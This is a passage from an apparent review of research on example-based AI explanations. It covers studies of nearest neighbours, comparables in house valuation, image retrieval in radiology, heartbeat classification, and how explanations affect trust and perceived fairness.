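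Cau and Spano's follow-up analysis suggests that the layout of the examples was not the main problem. The counterfactuals appeared in almost the same kind of table, with the differences highlighted in the same way, yet they seem to have more than doubled the odds of a right decision when the AI was wrong. Cau and Spano suspect that the counterfactuals sometimes confused people when the AI was right. But they seem to have had almost no effect in those cases, since an increase of 0.87 in the log-odds is nearly cancelled by a decrease of 0.84. The analysis was exploratory, but it makes sense that counterfactuals would help more than examples. They show which changes would alter the model's prediction, whereas a past application may differ from the new one in ways that don't affect it.

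Two other studies that Cau and Spano summarise also give little support to examples. Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation, including nearest neighbours, in a task where people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They judged each by whether people understood the model, recognised its uncertainty and trusted it to the right degree. For people with some knowledge of the task, showing how much each feature contributed met more of these aims than the other explanations. In a 2023 study of stock trading, Cau and colleagues compared examples with rules and with feature-based explanations. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often with examples than with either alternative.

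### Why the income study came out differently

These results conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose participants judged incomes and biographies more accurately with examples. That gain was borderline and may be partly due to chance, but the study also differed from Cau and Spano's in ways that could have affected the results.

Task knowledge is one possible explanation. Most people have some idea of what a truck driver or a professor earns, so they can tell whether a difference between two workers is important. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of loan decisions at 1.83 out of 5, and the right answer depended on what a particular lender had decided. But knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Yin found that people with some knowledge did better with feature contributions than with neighbours.

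The number of neighbours probably matters less. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, gave people between one and four examples to help them estimate house prices and salaries. Errors were lower with two or three examples than with one, but rose again with four. Going from Chen and colleagues' two neighbours to Cau and Spano's three should therefore make little difference by itself.

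A better candidate explanation is what the display showed about each neighbour. Chen and colleagues showed both the true label and the model's prediction, which gave people a useful warning when the model had misjudged both neighbours. Cau and Spano describe showing only the AI's prediction for each neighbour. An AI that rejects an application will usually have rejected similar ones too, so showing three more rejections mostly repeats its advice. Cau and Spano had expected people might go along with the majority.

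Adding the true labels might not have helped much here, because a random forest often makes almost no mistakes on its own training data. A developer could avoid this problem by taking the neighbours from data held back from training, but those neighbours would not be supporting examples in the strict sense.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with decisions only if it lets people verify the model's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information about the model's reliability can also help people decide when to use their own judgment. For example, seeing both labels can show people that the model mispredicted two neighbours.

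Some participants in a preliminary study by Zhang and colleagues used both labels more precisely. They saw the actual price of each comparable house next to the model's prediction. One noticed that the model had undervalued every comparable house, so they raised its estimate for the new one. This didn't work when the model had overvalued some houses and undervalued others. None of these studies compared the same neighbours with and without their true labels, which would be the most direct test.

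### Adjusting each example towards the new case

Property valuers have a standard way of using examples that don't quite match the house they are valuing. They take a recent sale, called a comparable, and adjust its price for each difference. Zhang and colleagues use a model to calculate the adjustments.

The simplest version applies one rate to each feature, such as a fixed amount per square foot. But extra space may be worth more in a small house than in a large one. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer a version they call trace adjustment, which moves from the comparable house to the new one in short steps. Each step creates a hypothetical house, and the price change at each step is based on the model's predictions.

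In one illustration, the new house has 910 square feet of living area, has a condition rating of 4 and is 2.34 miles from downtown. The first comparable house sold for $600,000.

| Change to the comparable | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

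A second comparable sold for $710,000, which comes to $662,300 after adjustments. The two comparables have example weights of 0.46 and 0.54, based on their similarity to the new house, so the estimate is 0.46 × 570,700 + 0.54 × 662,300, or about $620,200. Without the adjustments, it would have been $659,400. The figures are rounded.

Splitting the valuation into steps lets the user question a specific step. The last one adds $44,800 for moving the house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres). An estate agent would want a good reason for that increase, and would probably not have noticed it from the two sale prices alone.

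The illustration also shows that the estimate does not explain the model's prediction of $504,600, because the estimate is much higher. The adjustments come from the model, but they are applied to real sale prices, and the model had undervalued both comparables. Across many houses, though, Zhang and colleagues found that trace adjustments brought the estimate closer to the model's predictions than simpler methods did.

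Many paths can connect one house to another. The program looks for one that closely matches the model's predictions. To keep the path readable, it also penalizes changing many features in one step, changing the same feature twice, reversing direction, and taking steps of very unequal size. Stronger penalties make the path easier to follow but less faithful to the model.

#### What users did with the adjustments

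In the main study, 330 people recruited online estimated either house prices or developers' salaries. Each saw one of four displays: comparables alone, comparables with a linear formula fitted to them, comparables with simple adjustments, or comparables with trace adjustments. For each case, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Zhang and colleagues used the midpoint of that range as the person's estimate.

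People shown trace adjustments made smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). The other three displays did not differ reliably from one another, so simple adjustments were not reliably better than plain comparables. People rated the displays about equally easy to use.

This result favors trace adjustments, but people may not have reasoned better about the examples. Every display also included an estimate calculated from the comparables, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations had already shown that this estimate was most accurate with trace adjustments. People could have done better just by staying close to it. Some participants in the preliminary study also based their ranges on the spread of the adjusted prices, which trace adjustments narrow. A group that saw only the final estimate would have shown how much the examples and steps added. Because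 everyone saw comparables, the study also can't show whether comparables are better than no explanation.

People didn't always look at the steps either. In the preliminary study of 25 university students, several found the expanded table overwhelming and usually kept it closed. One said that the adjusted prices had convinced him after a few practice cases and that he felt too lazy to open the table.

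Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked changing one feature at a time because it matched their own practice. One warned that the hypothetical houses "lack real market prices and aren't reliable". This is a weakness of the method, because a past sale is evidence of what somebody actually paid, while each later step relies more on the model whose prediction the user is trying to check.

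### Language models in place of participants

Studies like these are slow and expensive, so Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried replacing the participants with language models. They adapted five earlier studies for 14 models, including several versions of GPT and Claude. One of the five was Chen and colleagues' study of incomes and biographies. The original cases were not available, so Kenny and colleagues built similar ones from the same kinds of data.

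Each language model judged 416 people's incomes under three conditions: without advice, with a random forest's prediction and a feature-based explanation, and with the prediction and two nearest neighbours. The models saw each neighbour's true label and the forest's prediction for it. Kenny and colleagues then checked whether ranking the conditions by each model's accuracy gave the same order as the human results, with examples first, no advice second and feature-based explanations last.

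All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with the human one, but so would half of the six possible orders of three conditions. Only four models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine had a correlation of 0.5, which means they swapped one neighbouring pair. The human order was partly arbitrary, since Chen and colleagues' participants did almost equally well alone and with feature-based explanations.

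The language models identified professions from the biographies so well without help that an explanation could hardly improve their accuracy, so Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results. This problem will affect more tasks as models become more capable.

Kenny and colleagues state when a language model should rank two displays correctly. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be people's average scores with the two displays, and let *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ be the amounts by which the language model's scores differ from them. The order is certain to be right if

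|*ε*₁ − *ε*₂| < |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|

A language model can therefore be far too accurate overall and still rank the displays correctly, as long as it is too accurate by about the same amount with each. In the income study, people scored 10 points higher with examples than alone, so the model's errors could differ by several points between the two without reversing the order. In the hotel study, people scored only about one point higher with examples than with the random heatmap, so a small difference in the errors could reverse it. Kenny and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, more of the models agreed with the human order when the gap between the human results was larger.

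Running a language model more times doesn't solve this. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 repetitions usually recovered the order that a model gave with all the data, but that order can itself be wrong.

Language models also have few of the difficulties people have with tables. For the income task, Kenny and colleagues gave the model every field of both neighbours and told it to reason step by step. The models were therefore more like Chen and colleagues' participants, who had to think aloud, than like someone who glances at a table and accepts the advice. Tests on language models can't show whether people would read a third loan application or open a table of price adjustments.

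Kenny and colleagues recommend language models as a supplement to user studies. A developer with ten possible displays could use language models to find confusing instructions and drop the displays that do much worse than the rest, then test the remaining few on people. Language models are least likely to correctly judge the small differences between good displays, which matter most in the final choice.

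## What happens when clinicians are shown similar past cases

Doctors compared patients with past cases long before anyone needed to explain a model. A radiologist unsure about a scan might look in a textbook, ask a colleague or search the hospital's archive for something similar. Image retrieval software automates the search. The radiologist typically marks an abnormal area, and the software shows the most similar stored images and those patients' eventual diagnoses.

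Past cases used this way are evidence about the patient, even when there is no prediction to explain. They can also be evidence about a model: if a classifier labels a scan as sarcoidosis, similar training scans may help the radiologist judge how it reached that label and whether to believe it. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of image retrieval in radiology, lists diagnostic support and explaining AI predictions as separate uses.

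A radiologist can use similar past cases to learn about a patient or about a model, and these uses need different cases and different tests. Cases from any archive can help with the patient, as long as the diagnoses are reliable and the resemblance is medically relevant. To learn about the model, the radiologist needs the cases it relies on, even if they are poor matches. Better diagnoses show that doctors learned something about patients from the cases, but doctors can improve a great deal without being able to predict what the model will do or when it will fail.

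In practice, it can be hard to separate the effect of showing doctors similar images from the effect of giving them a prediction, because the images' labels also amount to a prediction. If five of the six retrieved images are labelled melanoma, the doctor can follow that majority without comparing any images.

### Lung disease on CT scans

*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest improvement. Six readers diagnosed 50 CT scans showing 24 interstitial lung diseases and similar conditions, many of them rare. They first worked without help, then diagnosed the same scans about two months later with retrieval software from Siemens. Three final-year medical students improved from 18%, 28% and 44% correct to 84%, 82% and 90%. Three residents (doctors training in radiology) improved from 56%, 56% and 70% to 94%, 90% and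 96%. The students did better with the software than the residents did without it.

Nobody told the readers the right answers between the two rounds, so remembering the scans is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. A bigger problem is that the software did more than retrieve images. It included a textbook with an entry on each disease, and readers could filter the results by clinical details such as whether the disease was chronic or infectious. It also gave them names to choose from, including diseases such as Swyer-James syndrome that a student might not know and so would be unlikely to suggest unaided. The correct disease was always in the database because the researchers had picked only patients whose diseases it covered.

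Another result from the same study suggests that this extra information mattered a lot. Readers also chose the main visual pattern in each scan, such as honeycombing, from a menu of ten that they had in both rounds. On this task the students improved only from 60% to 83%, and the residents from 76% to 85%. The software seems to have helped readers less with recognising patterns than with working out which disease a pattern indicated, and a textbook could provide much of that second kind of help.

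*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Siemens product but let readers consult other sources throughout. Two residents each diagnosed 14 scans without the software, then diagnosed the same scans with it six weeks later. Together they got 10 of 28 diagnoses right without it and 13 with it, and one resident accounted for the whole improvement. (The study's abstract compares 35.7% with 53.6%, but the second figure comes from sessions with different patients, in which using the software was optional.) This improvement is far smaller than the gains reported in 2021, but the task was also harder, because the residents had no patient history and only their first diagnosis counted, whereas Pogarell and colleagues accepted any of three. The study is also too small to rule out a useful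 benefit.

Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, also let readers use their normal sources. Eight radiologists read 27 chest scans each without retrieval software and 27 different ones with it. The abstract says that overall accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But those figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up:

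| | Correct without the software | Correct with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist looked something up | 34.7% of 95 readings | 42.2% of 154 readings |
| Radiologist looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 readings | 58.3% of 60 readings |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 readings | 46.7% of 214 readings |

Across all readings, the radiologists made 97 correct diagnoses without the software and 100 with it. Accuracy rose more in each of the first two rows than overall because the mix of cases changed. With a convenient tool, the radiologists looked things up for scans they would previously have diagnosed alone. If those scans were moderately difficult, moving them from the second row to the first would raise the average accuracy in both rows without any more correct diagnoses.

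The same shift complicates the study's main result, a 31.3% reduction in reading time. That figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for whether the radiologist looked something up. The unadjusted average fell by about 20%, from 279 to 222 seconds. The radiologists also used the software only in the second phase, 9 to 15 months after the first, when they had more experience of both chest scans and the study. The software plausibly saved time, since it linked directly to articles in an online radiology encyclopaedia that radiologists would otherwise have had to search for, but faster access to those articles is a different benefit from learning from similar images.

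### A better-controlled study

*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of these problems. Thirty-six radiologists each read eight MRI scans of tumours and other lesions in or around the eye, four with retrieval software and four without. Half the radiologists had the software for the first four scans and half for the last four. All of them could use Google and their usual reference sites throughout. A specialist who didn't know which readings had involved the software judged whether each diagnosis was accurate enough to lead to the right treatment.

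The radiologists' accuracy was 63.2% without the software and 73.6% with it, and their reading time hardly changed. This is the best evidence here that retrieved cases help doctors diagnose patients, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Most of the radiologists had little or no experience with such scans, so the benefit could be smaller for specialists.

Rumberger and colleagues put more emphasis on a comparison by the tools that readers actually used. Accuracy was 55.9% with the usual references alone, 70.6% with retrieval alone and 83.3% with both. These differences are harder to interpret because readers chose their own tools. They used no reference in 43 of 144 readings without access to the software, usually because they recognised the lesion at once, but in only 11 readings with access. Leaving out those readings removes many more easy cases from the readings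 without access than from those with it. The 10-point difference between readings with and without access to the software doesn't have this problem.

With the software, accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 cases and fell for nine. In three of those nine, two of the three radiologists working without the software were right, but none of the three using it were. With so few readers per case, chance could explain some of these reversals, but a similar-looking past case with a different disease could also have misled the radiologists.

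Doctors don't always agree on how similar two cases are. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (2024), two radiologists rated how closely retrieved chest scans resembled the originals. One gave 76% of the scans a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and the other gave 53% of them a score that high.

### Comparing skin lesions or counting labels

Two dermatology studies of retrieved images reached opposite results, probably because they displayed the images differently. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested one dermatologist and eight residents. Each reader sorted 100 images of skin lesions into seven categories. A day later, they sorted the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees and each shown with the six most similar images and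 their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

However, taking the most common diagnosis among the six images would have been right 89.2% of the time. Two of the nine readers beat this rule on their own set of lesions, and the other seven did worse. Readers corrected 224 of their mistakes and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the wrong answer matched the most common diagnosis. These results don't show whether readers compared the lesions or mostly followed the labels.

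Readers may also have learned how common each diagnosis was. Almost 80% of the test images were ordinary moles, so someone who answered "mole" every time would have beaten the unaided average while missing every melanoma. Readers wrongly diagnosed melanoma 171 times without help and 81 times with the retrieved images. Seeing so many images labelled as moles could have made them less suspicious, but they also missed fewer melanomas (14 of 64 instead of 21), so they didn't become less careful overall. No group repeated the task unaided, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a second look a day later.

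*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test with 302 readers from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists. Readers diagnosed each lesion first without help, then with one of several kinds of help. Seeing a network's probability for each of the seven categories raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing similar images retrieved by the same network did not improve accuracy, even though readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the images and 4.6 seconds on the probabilities.

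The display in this study showed the four closest images from every diagnostic category, so readers couldn't choose a diagnosis by counting labels and had to judge which images matched best. The study is therefore a purer test of whether doctors can reason from resemblance, and seeing the images did not help them on average.

The display was also difficult to use. It had 28 small images on a website designed mainly for phones and tablets. For each category, it showed the closest matches to the case, and matches like these made it harder for lay people to spot a wrongly labelled dog. Readers enlarged few of the images, and fewer as they went on. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another form of retrieval might work better. The later result from Gassner and colleagues is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that their display gave the answer away.

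In a further experiment, Tschandl and colleagues altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis, and readers at every level of experience did worse than they had alone. The experiment didn't include retrieved images, though it would have been a good test of them, because a doctor who sees that the images don't match the lesion has a reason to reject the answer.

### Why hospitals rarely use image retrieval

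Spada and colleagues say in their review that few hospitals use retrieval in everyday practice, although 48% of European radiologists report using some kind of AI. Most of those tools detect abnormalities, classify them or help to write reports. They also say that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology. That seems to be wrong, since both Pogarell and colleagues and Böttcher and colleagues describe the Siemens software as commercially available. Its availability doesn't contradict the claim that few hospitals use retrieval.

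Spada and colleagues blame a shortage of databases with verified diagnoses, the lack of a standard way to measure retrieval quality, and uncertainty about how regulators will treat such tools. Verified diagnoses matter because retrieving a very similar image with the wrong diagnosis is worse than retrieving no image.

Another obstacle is that the right kind of similarity depends on the question. A radiologist identifying a tumour wants cases with a similar shape and texture, while one judging whether treatment is working wants cases in which the tumour changed in a similar way over time. Current systems generally use the same measure of similarity for every question. Spada and colleagues propose searching for similar sequences of scans instead of single images, but nobody has yet built such a system for radiology.

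### Heartbeats and an editable input

In the studies so far, the cases mainly informed doctors about patients. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) instead used cases to help doctors judge a model. The model was a neural network that sorted single heartbeats from electrocardiograms into one normal and three abnormal classes. It was right 98.3% of the time, mainly because 89% of the heartbeats were normal. For two of the abnormal classes, it was right only about 70% of the time.

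Eleven physicians and three medical students thought aloud while using three displays. One highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most to the network and gave the probability of its prediction. Another showed the 50 nearest training heartbeats, with a chart of their labels and a plot of their overlaid traces. The third display added an editor that let users stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the heartbeat and see how the neighbours changed. Each display came with 12 heartbeats, four of them wrongly classified.

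| | Highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that participants agreed with | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions that participants agreed with | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Neighbours look much better than highlights here, but each figure for wrong predictions comes from only 56 decisions, and Suresh and colleagues report no significance test. Participants who didn't agree with a wrong prediction may have just been unsure, so the lower figures don't mean that they found the right diagnosis. The displays also used different predictions. With highlights, the prediction was the network's most probable class, while with neighbours it was the most common label among the 50. Participants shown neighbours could therefore see directly when the vote behind a prediction was close.

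Participants' comments are more informative than the percentages. With highlights, seven of them leaned towards the right answer and then persuaded themselves to accept the network's wrong one. With neighbours, one participant rejected a prediction of "normal" because the normal neighbours had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, and the new heartbeat didn't. The participant was right, but this reasoning was about the patient and would have worked just as well with heartbeats from a textbook.

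The editor let participants test ideas about the network. One participant thought the network had classified a heartbeat as ventricular ectopic (an early beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart) because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching the beat would move the neighbours towards normal. It did, and the participant became more confident in the diagnosis, explaining, "If I can predict what's going to happen I'm more likely to be confident."

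That is successful forward prediction, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. Another participant gave a rule that sounds like the opposite, that the main spike should be *broad* in this type of heartbeat. The two may have been talking about different parts of the trace. If they were talking about the same part, the first participant had correctly worked out what the network responds to, but took it as support for the diagnosis when it was a reason to doubt it.

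The editor also didn't make participants better at resisting wrong predictions, even though they always used it last, when they had the most practice. Sometimes a change that they expected to make the heartbeat look more abnormal shifted its neighbours towards normal instead. They then sensibly trusted the output less, but they couldn't explain what had happened. The network had probably learned the abnormal classes poorly because it had too few examples of them. Participants didn't think of this explanation, either here or when they saw poorly matching neighbours, but they understood it when the researchers explained it afterwards.

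### Learning about a model before using it

Warning users about such weaknesses in advance might therefore work better than letting users find them case by case. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, tried using neighbours to introduce a model to its users. Sixteen therapists watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and assessed how far the patients could move and whether they made compensating movements such as leaning. A neural network trained on data from 15 patients assessed the same things.

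The introductory display showed a map of the training data with the new video's nearest neighbours. For each neighbour, therapists could look up the patient's condition, how well the network had done, and how much human therapists had agreed with each other. The network's performance on the neighbours resembles the most useful information in the income and biography study, where people grew suspicious when they saw that the model had been wrong about both neighbours. The usual display of similar patients and their diagnoses doesn't include this evidence about the model's record.

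Each therapist worked under two conditions, one with this display and one without. Both included a feature-based explanation of each output. In each condition, the therapist assessed eight videos, first alone and then with the network's output, which was wrong for four of them.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the introduction improved reliance, but their results hardly support this. Therapists made the right decision 89.6% of the time with the introduction and 88.9% without it, a difference of about one decision. (The discussion section gives the difference as 2.7%, which doesn't match the table.)

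When the network was wrong, therapists' scores (an average that balances missed problems against false alarms) fell by 7 points with the introduction and 11 without it. This is only weak evidence that the introduction helped, because the two conditions differed from the start. Over all the videos, therapists scored 86 with the introduction and 81 without it before seeing any output, and 84 and 78 afterwards, so most of the final gap was already there. In both conditions, they did slightly worse with the network than alone, which isn't surprising when half of its outputs were wrong.

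The design could also have hidden a real benefit, because therapists who began with the introduction could carry what they had learned into the condition without it, making the two conditions look more alike. Suresh and colleagues tried to limit this problem by telling participants that each display used a different model. It would be safer to give the introduction to only half of the therapists. Researchers could then remove the neighbours and ask both groups to predict the network's assessments of new patients, including the ones it gets wrong.

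## How examples affect trust, satisfaction and perceived fairness

Researchers measure people's opinions of an explanation separately from how well they perform with it, because the two may not match. They didn't match in Buçinca and colleagues' decision experiment, or for typical numerals in Ford and Keane's study. Opinions still matter because a patient or customer who dislikes a system may refuse to use it.

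Trust ratings are especially hard to interpret because higher trust is good only if the model is reliable. Suppose an estate agency has two valuation models, one usually within 5% of the sale price and the other often off by 30%. Clients rate their trust in each at 4 out of 7. If showing them the supporting sales raises both ratings to 5, they become more willing to act on bad valuations as well as good ones. It would be much better if the ratings moved to 5 for the good model and 3 for the bad one, even though average trust would stay at 4.

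### Convincing people and informing them

In an early test, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) built a program that predicts blood-alcohol levels from similar past cases. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* reports that people responded significantly better to explanations that used these cases than to explanations that used rules. Drinking is a favourable subject for such a test because most adults have some idea of how it affects people.

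Even here, a user can misread a case, because blood alcohol rises for a while after someone stops drinking and then falls. If the past drinker stopped an hour ago and the new one stopped two hours ago, the new drinker's extra hour could mean a higher or lower level. Nugent and Cunningham address this by fitting a simple linear model to the black-box model's predictions near the new case, as Adhikari and colleagues later did for houses. The slope for time shows whether the prediction is rising or falling at that point. Their program uses the slopes to choose a relevant past case and can also describe them to the user in words.

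*The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) tested explanations that combined a case with explanatory text and a measure of how likely the prediction was to be correct. In the preliminary evaluation, being right mattered for users' confidence, and notes of caution about uncertain predictions appeared to damage it, although such notes should lower confidence in those predictions.

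Bilgic and Mooney (2005) used a test that separates informing people from persuading them. Their program recommended books, and one of its explanations listed books the user had already rated, with the influence of each on the recommendation. These are unusually clear supporting examples, because the user supplied the labels and knows what they mean. The test has three steps:

1. The user rates the recommended book after seeing only the explanation.
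2. The user reads the book. (In the experiment, reading about it had to stand in for reading all of it.)
3. The user rates it again.

A good explanation leads to the same rating both times. If someone gives a book 5 at first and 3 later, the explanation oversold it, and they may have wasted their money. If they give it 2 and then 4, the explanation undersold it, and they might have missed a book they would have enjoyed. The average difference between the ratings is not enough, since these two errors cancel out. Researchers also need to check whether the books that people rated highly at first are the ones they rated highly later.

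The list of influential books had no significant benefit on this test. A bookseller who measured only sales could still have found it useful, but that benefit might not have lasted once customers noticed that they were buying books they didn't like.

In *Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested something closer to the comparison between the estate agency's two models. They let people check training examples with high or low influence on a prediction, and varied how well the model performed. Trust rose significantly only when the examples had high influence and the model performed well. The researchers suggest that people in this condition had more similar facts to justify their actions.

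This is encouraging because showing influential examples did not significantly raise trust in the poor model, though ideally that trust would have fallen. Trusting a good model more also doesn't help people spot its occasional mistakes.

### What people prefer

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) reports 4,970 choices between explanations, made by 455 people recruited online. For each choice, people saw an input, a neural network's prediction and two explanations, and picked the better explanation. The example-based explanation showed the training examples whose embeddings at the network's last convolutional layer were most similar to the input's. The table gives the share of comparisons that each type of explanation won.

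| Input | Nearest training examples | Most popular alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 89.6% | 50.8% (heatmap) |
| Heartbeat traces | 84.8% | 42.0% (heatmap) |
| Recordings of single words | 70.9% | 48.1% (heatmap) |
| Tweets | 43.7% | 70.4% (LIME's word scores) |

Each win for one explanation is a loss for another, so the average for each kind of input is 50%. Examples were far ahead for every kind of input except tweets, where they scored slightly below average. Jeyakumar and colleagues note that the nearest training tweets could seem unrelated to the new one. For a tweet about cooking, one of the supporting tweets read "glee club party".

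The most surprising result is that participants strongly preferred the examples even for heartbeats. Jeyakumar and colleagues expected participants to know too little about heartbeats to classify them, so they included the true label in the attention-check question. Anyone can see that two heartbeat traces have a similar shape, but knowing whether the similarity matters takes expertise like that of the physicians in Suresh and colleagues' study.

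Heatmaps may have lost partly because they were informative. Jeyakumar and colleagues describe a heatmap that highlights the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane, when people would expect it to highlight the aeroplane. This heatmap is a useful warning, because a network that relies on the sky may fail to recognise an aeroplane in a hangar. The nearest training examples would probably be more aeroplanes in the sky, which would look like good support for the label, and few people would notice the problem. Jeyakumar and colleagues rightly say that their results show which explanations appeal to laypeople, and don't show that any method is inherently superior.

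### When a diagnosis keeps changing

How much people like an explanation can also depend on when they see it. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 113 students played a patient with stomach trouble who consults a simulated AI system, MediBot, over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first suspected giardia (an infection from contaminated water), then irritable bowel syndrome, and finally coeliac disease, which was correct. One group saw no explanations. The others saw written reasons alone, with charts, or with examples of similar patients MediBot had supposedly seen before.

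The explanations made almost no difference to people's ratings in the first two weeks or the last two. In weeks 3 and 4, when the diagnosis was going wrong, people who saw examples were more satisfied than those who saw written reasons alone or no explanation. They also trusted MediBot more than people who saw no explanation. Charts increased satisfaction and trust just as much, and only charts significantly raised ratings of usefulness.

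Alam and Mueller consider this valuable because a real patient might abandon the system or seek a second opinion at this point. They argue that MediBot's early diagnoses were reasonable, since each was the most likely one given the evidence so far. But the patient had coeliac disease, and a second opinion might have led to the right test sooner. The examples were part of the script and had no effect on MediBot's answers. The experiment shows that plausible past cases can help maintain trust in a system while it is wrong. They might do the same for a careless system, but Alam and Mueller did not test this.

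In an earlier experiment with 80 students, one group read a tutorial before the first consultation to prepare them for a mistake. It explained how MediBot makes diagnoses, with one example where its first diagnosis was right and another where it was wrong. Over the six weeks, this group's weekly satisfaction ratings were no higher than those of people who got no explanation, but afterwards they agreed more strongly that they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis.

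### People on the receiving end

Someone refused a loan may care more about whether the decision was fair than whether the model is useful. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied this with invented cases in which a computer system decided against someone. In one, a 35-year-old driver called Sarah fails to qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The example-based explanation tells her about Claire, a 38-year-old previous customer with similar driving habits who had an accident the following year. Other explanations listed how much each factor counted, stated what would have to change for a different decision, or gave statistics about groups of people like Sarah.

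Binns and colleagues ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people saw either one kind of explanation throughout or none, and the kind of explanation generally made little difference to how just the decisions seemed. In the second, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same person. They judged the process less fair with the example-based explanation than with the one that stated what would have to change for the decision to differ, and they sometimes rated it below the other two as well. People usually get only one explanation of a decision, so they may often not notice this difference, although someone who applies to several lenders could compare explanations.

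One possible reason is that a past case doesn't show people anything they can change. Sarah can't do anything about Claire's accident, whereas an applicant who learns that another £2,000 of income would have secured the loan can try to earn more or borrow less.

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared the same four kinds of explanation using a real model that predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, with about 67% accuracy. Each of 160 online workers rated the fairness of six predictions. The example-based explanation gave the percentage of past defendants with identical recorded features whose outcome matched the prediction. If no past defendant had identical features, it described the most similar one. Workers rated this explanation as less fair than the list of factors and the group statistics, but the differences were not quite significant (p = 0.06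 and 0.08).

A low fairness rating can also be a sign that an explanation is working. Two of the six predictions were about defendants for whom a model trained on the original data would have given a different answer if their race alone had been different. People correctly rated these predictions as less fair than the others. The gap tended to be wider with examples than with the list of factors, though again the evidence was borderline (p = 0.07).

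The explanation that stated what would change the prediction exposed the problem more directly, because it could show that the prediction depended on the defendant's race. But it lowered fairness ratings mainly among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the participants thought using race was fair or had no strong view. Average fairness ratings therefore depend on the raters' existing views as well as on the explanation.

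### Is it arbitrary to judge people by resemblance?

Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people, some of whom objected to judging one person by what happened to another. One said a colleague's poor performance after a promotion did not mean the next candidate would also perform badly, since it could have had other causes. Another thought a lender should consider an applicant's ability to pay, rather than "characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan".

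It is easy to see why Sarah would object. Claire may have had her accident because of black ice or another driver, and Sarah had no say in which past customer resembled her most. If that customer had had a clean record, the same facts about Sarah would have seemed to support a lower premium. The two women are also alike only in what the insurer recorded. One of Dodge and colleagues' participants raised this concern, asking, "is anyone really identical if more things considered".

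Displaying only a single past case is part of the problem, because it makes a decision look more arbitrary than it may be. A random forest can draw on well over a hundred records, as Koster and Krüger's did when predicting one man's salary. Showing more evidence doesn't always help, though. Another participant thought it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. No number of cases would satisfy someone who thinks other people's behaviour is irrelevant.

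A defender of example-based explanations can reply that they may seem unfair because they describe the model accurately. If Sarah's insurer uses a random forest, her predicted risk is a weighted average of what happened to other drivers. A chart of her age, mileage and speeding might seem fairer because it mentions only facts about her, but it would describe the same forest. An insurer that chose the chart for this reason would be hiding what she objects to. Binns and colleagues similarly warn about explanations that make decisions seem more just by exploiting people's biases.

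This reply is convincing for forests and nearest-neighbour models, but it doesn't fit the logistic regression in Dodge and colleagues' experiment. A logistic regression adds up a fixed score for each feature, such as age or number of past convictions, and converts the total into a probability. It does not look up similar defendants. For 16% of the test defendants, the model predicted the opposite of the outcome for most people with identical features in the training data. Participants who objected to the comparison were therefore judging what Dodge and colleagues call the "explained process", not the model's actual process.

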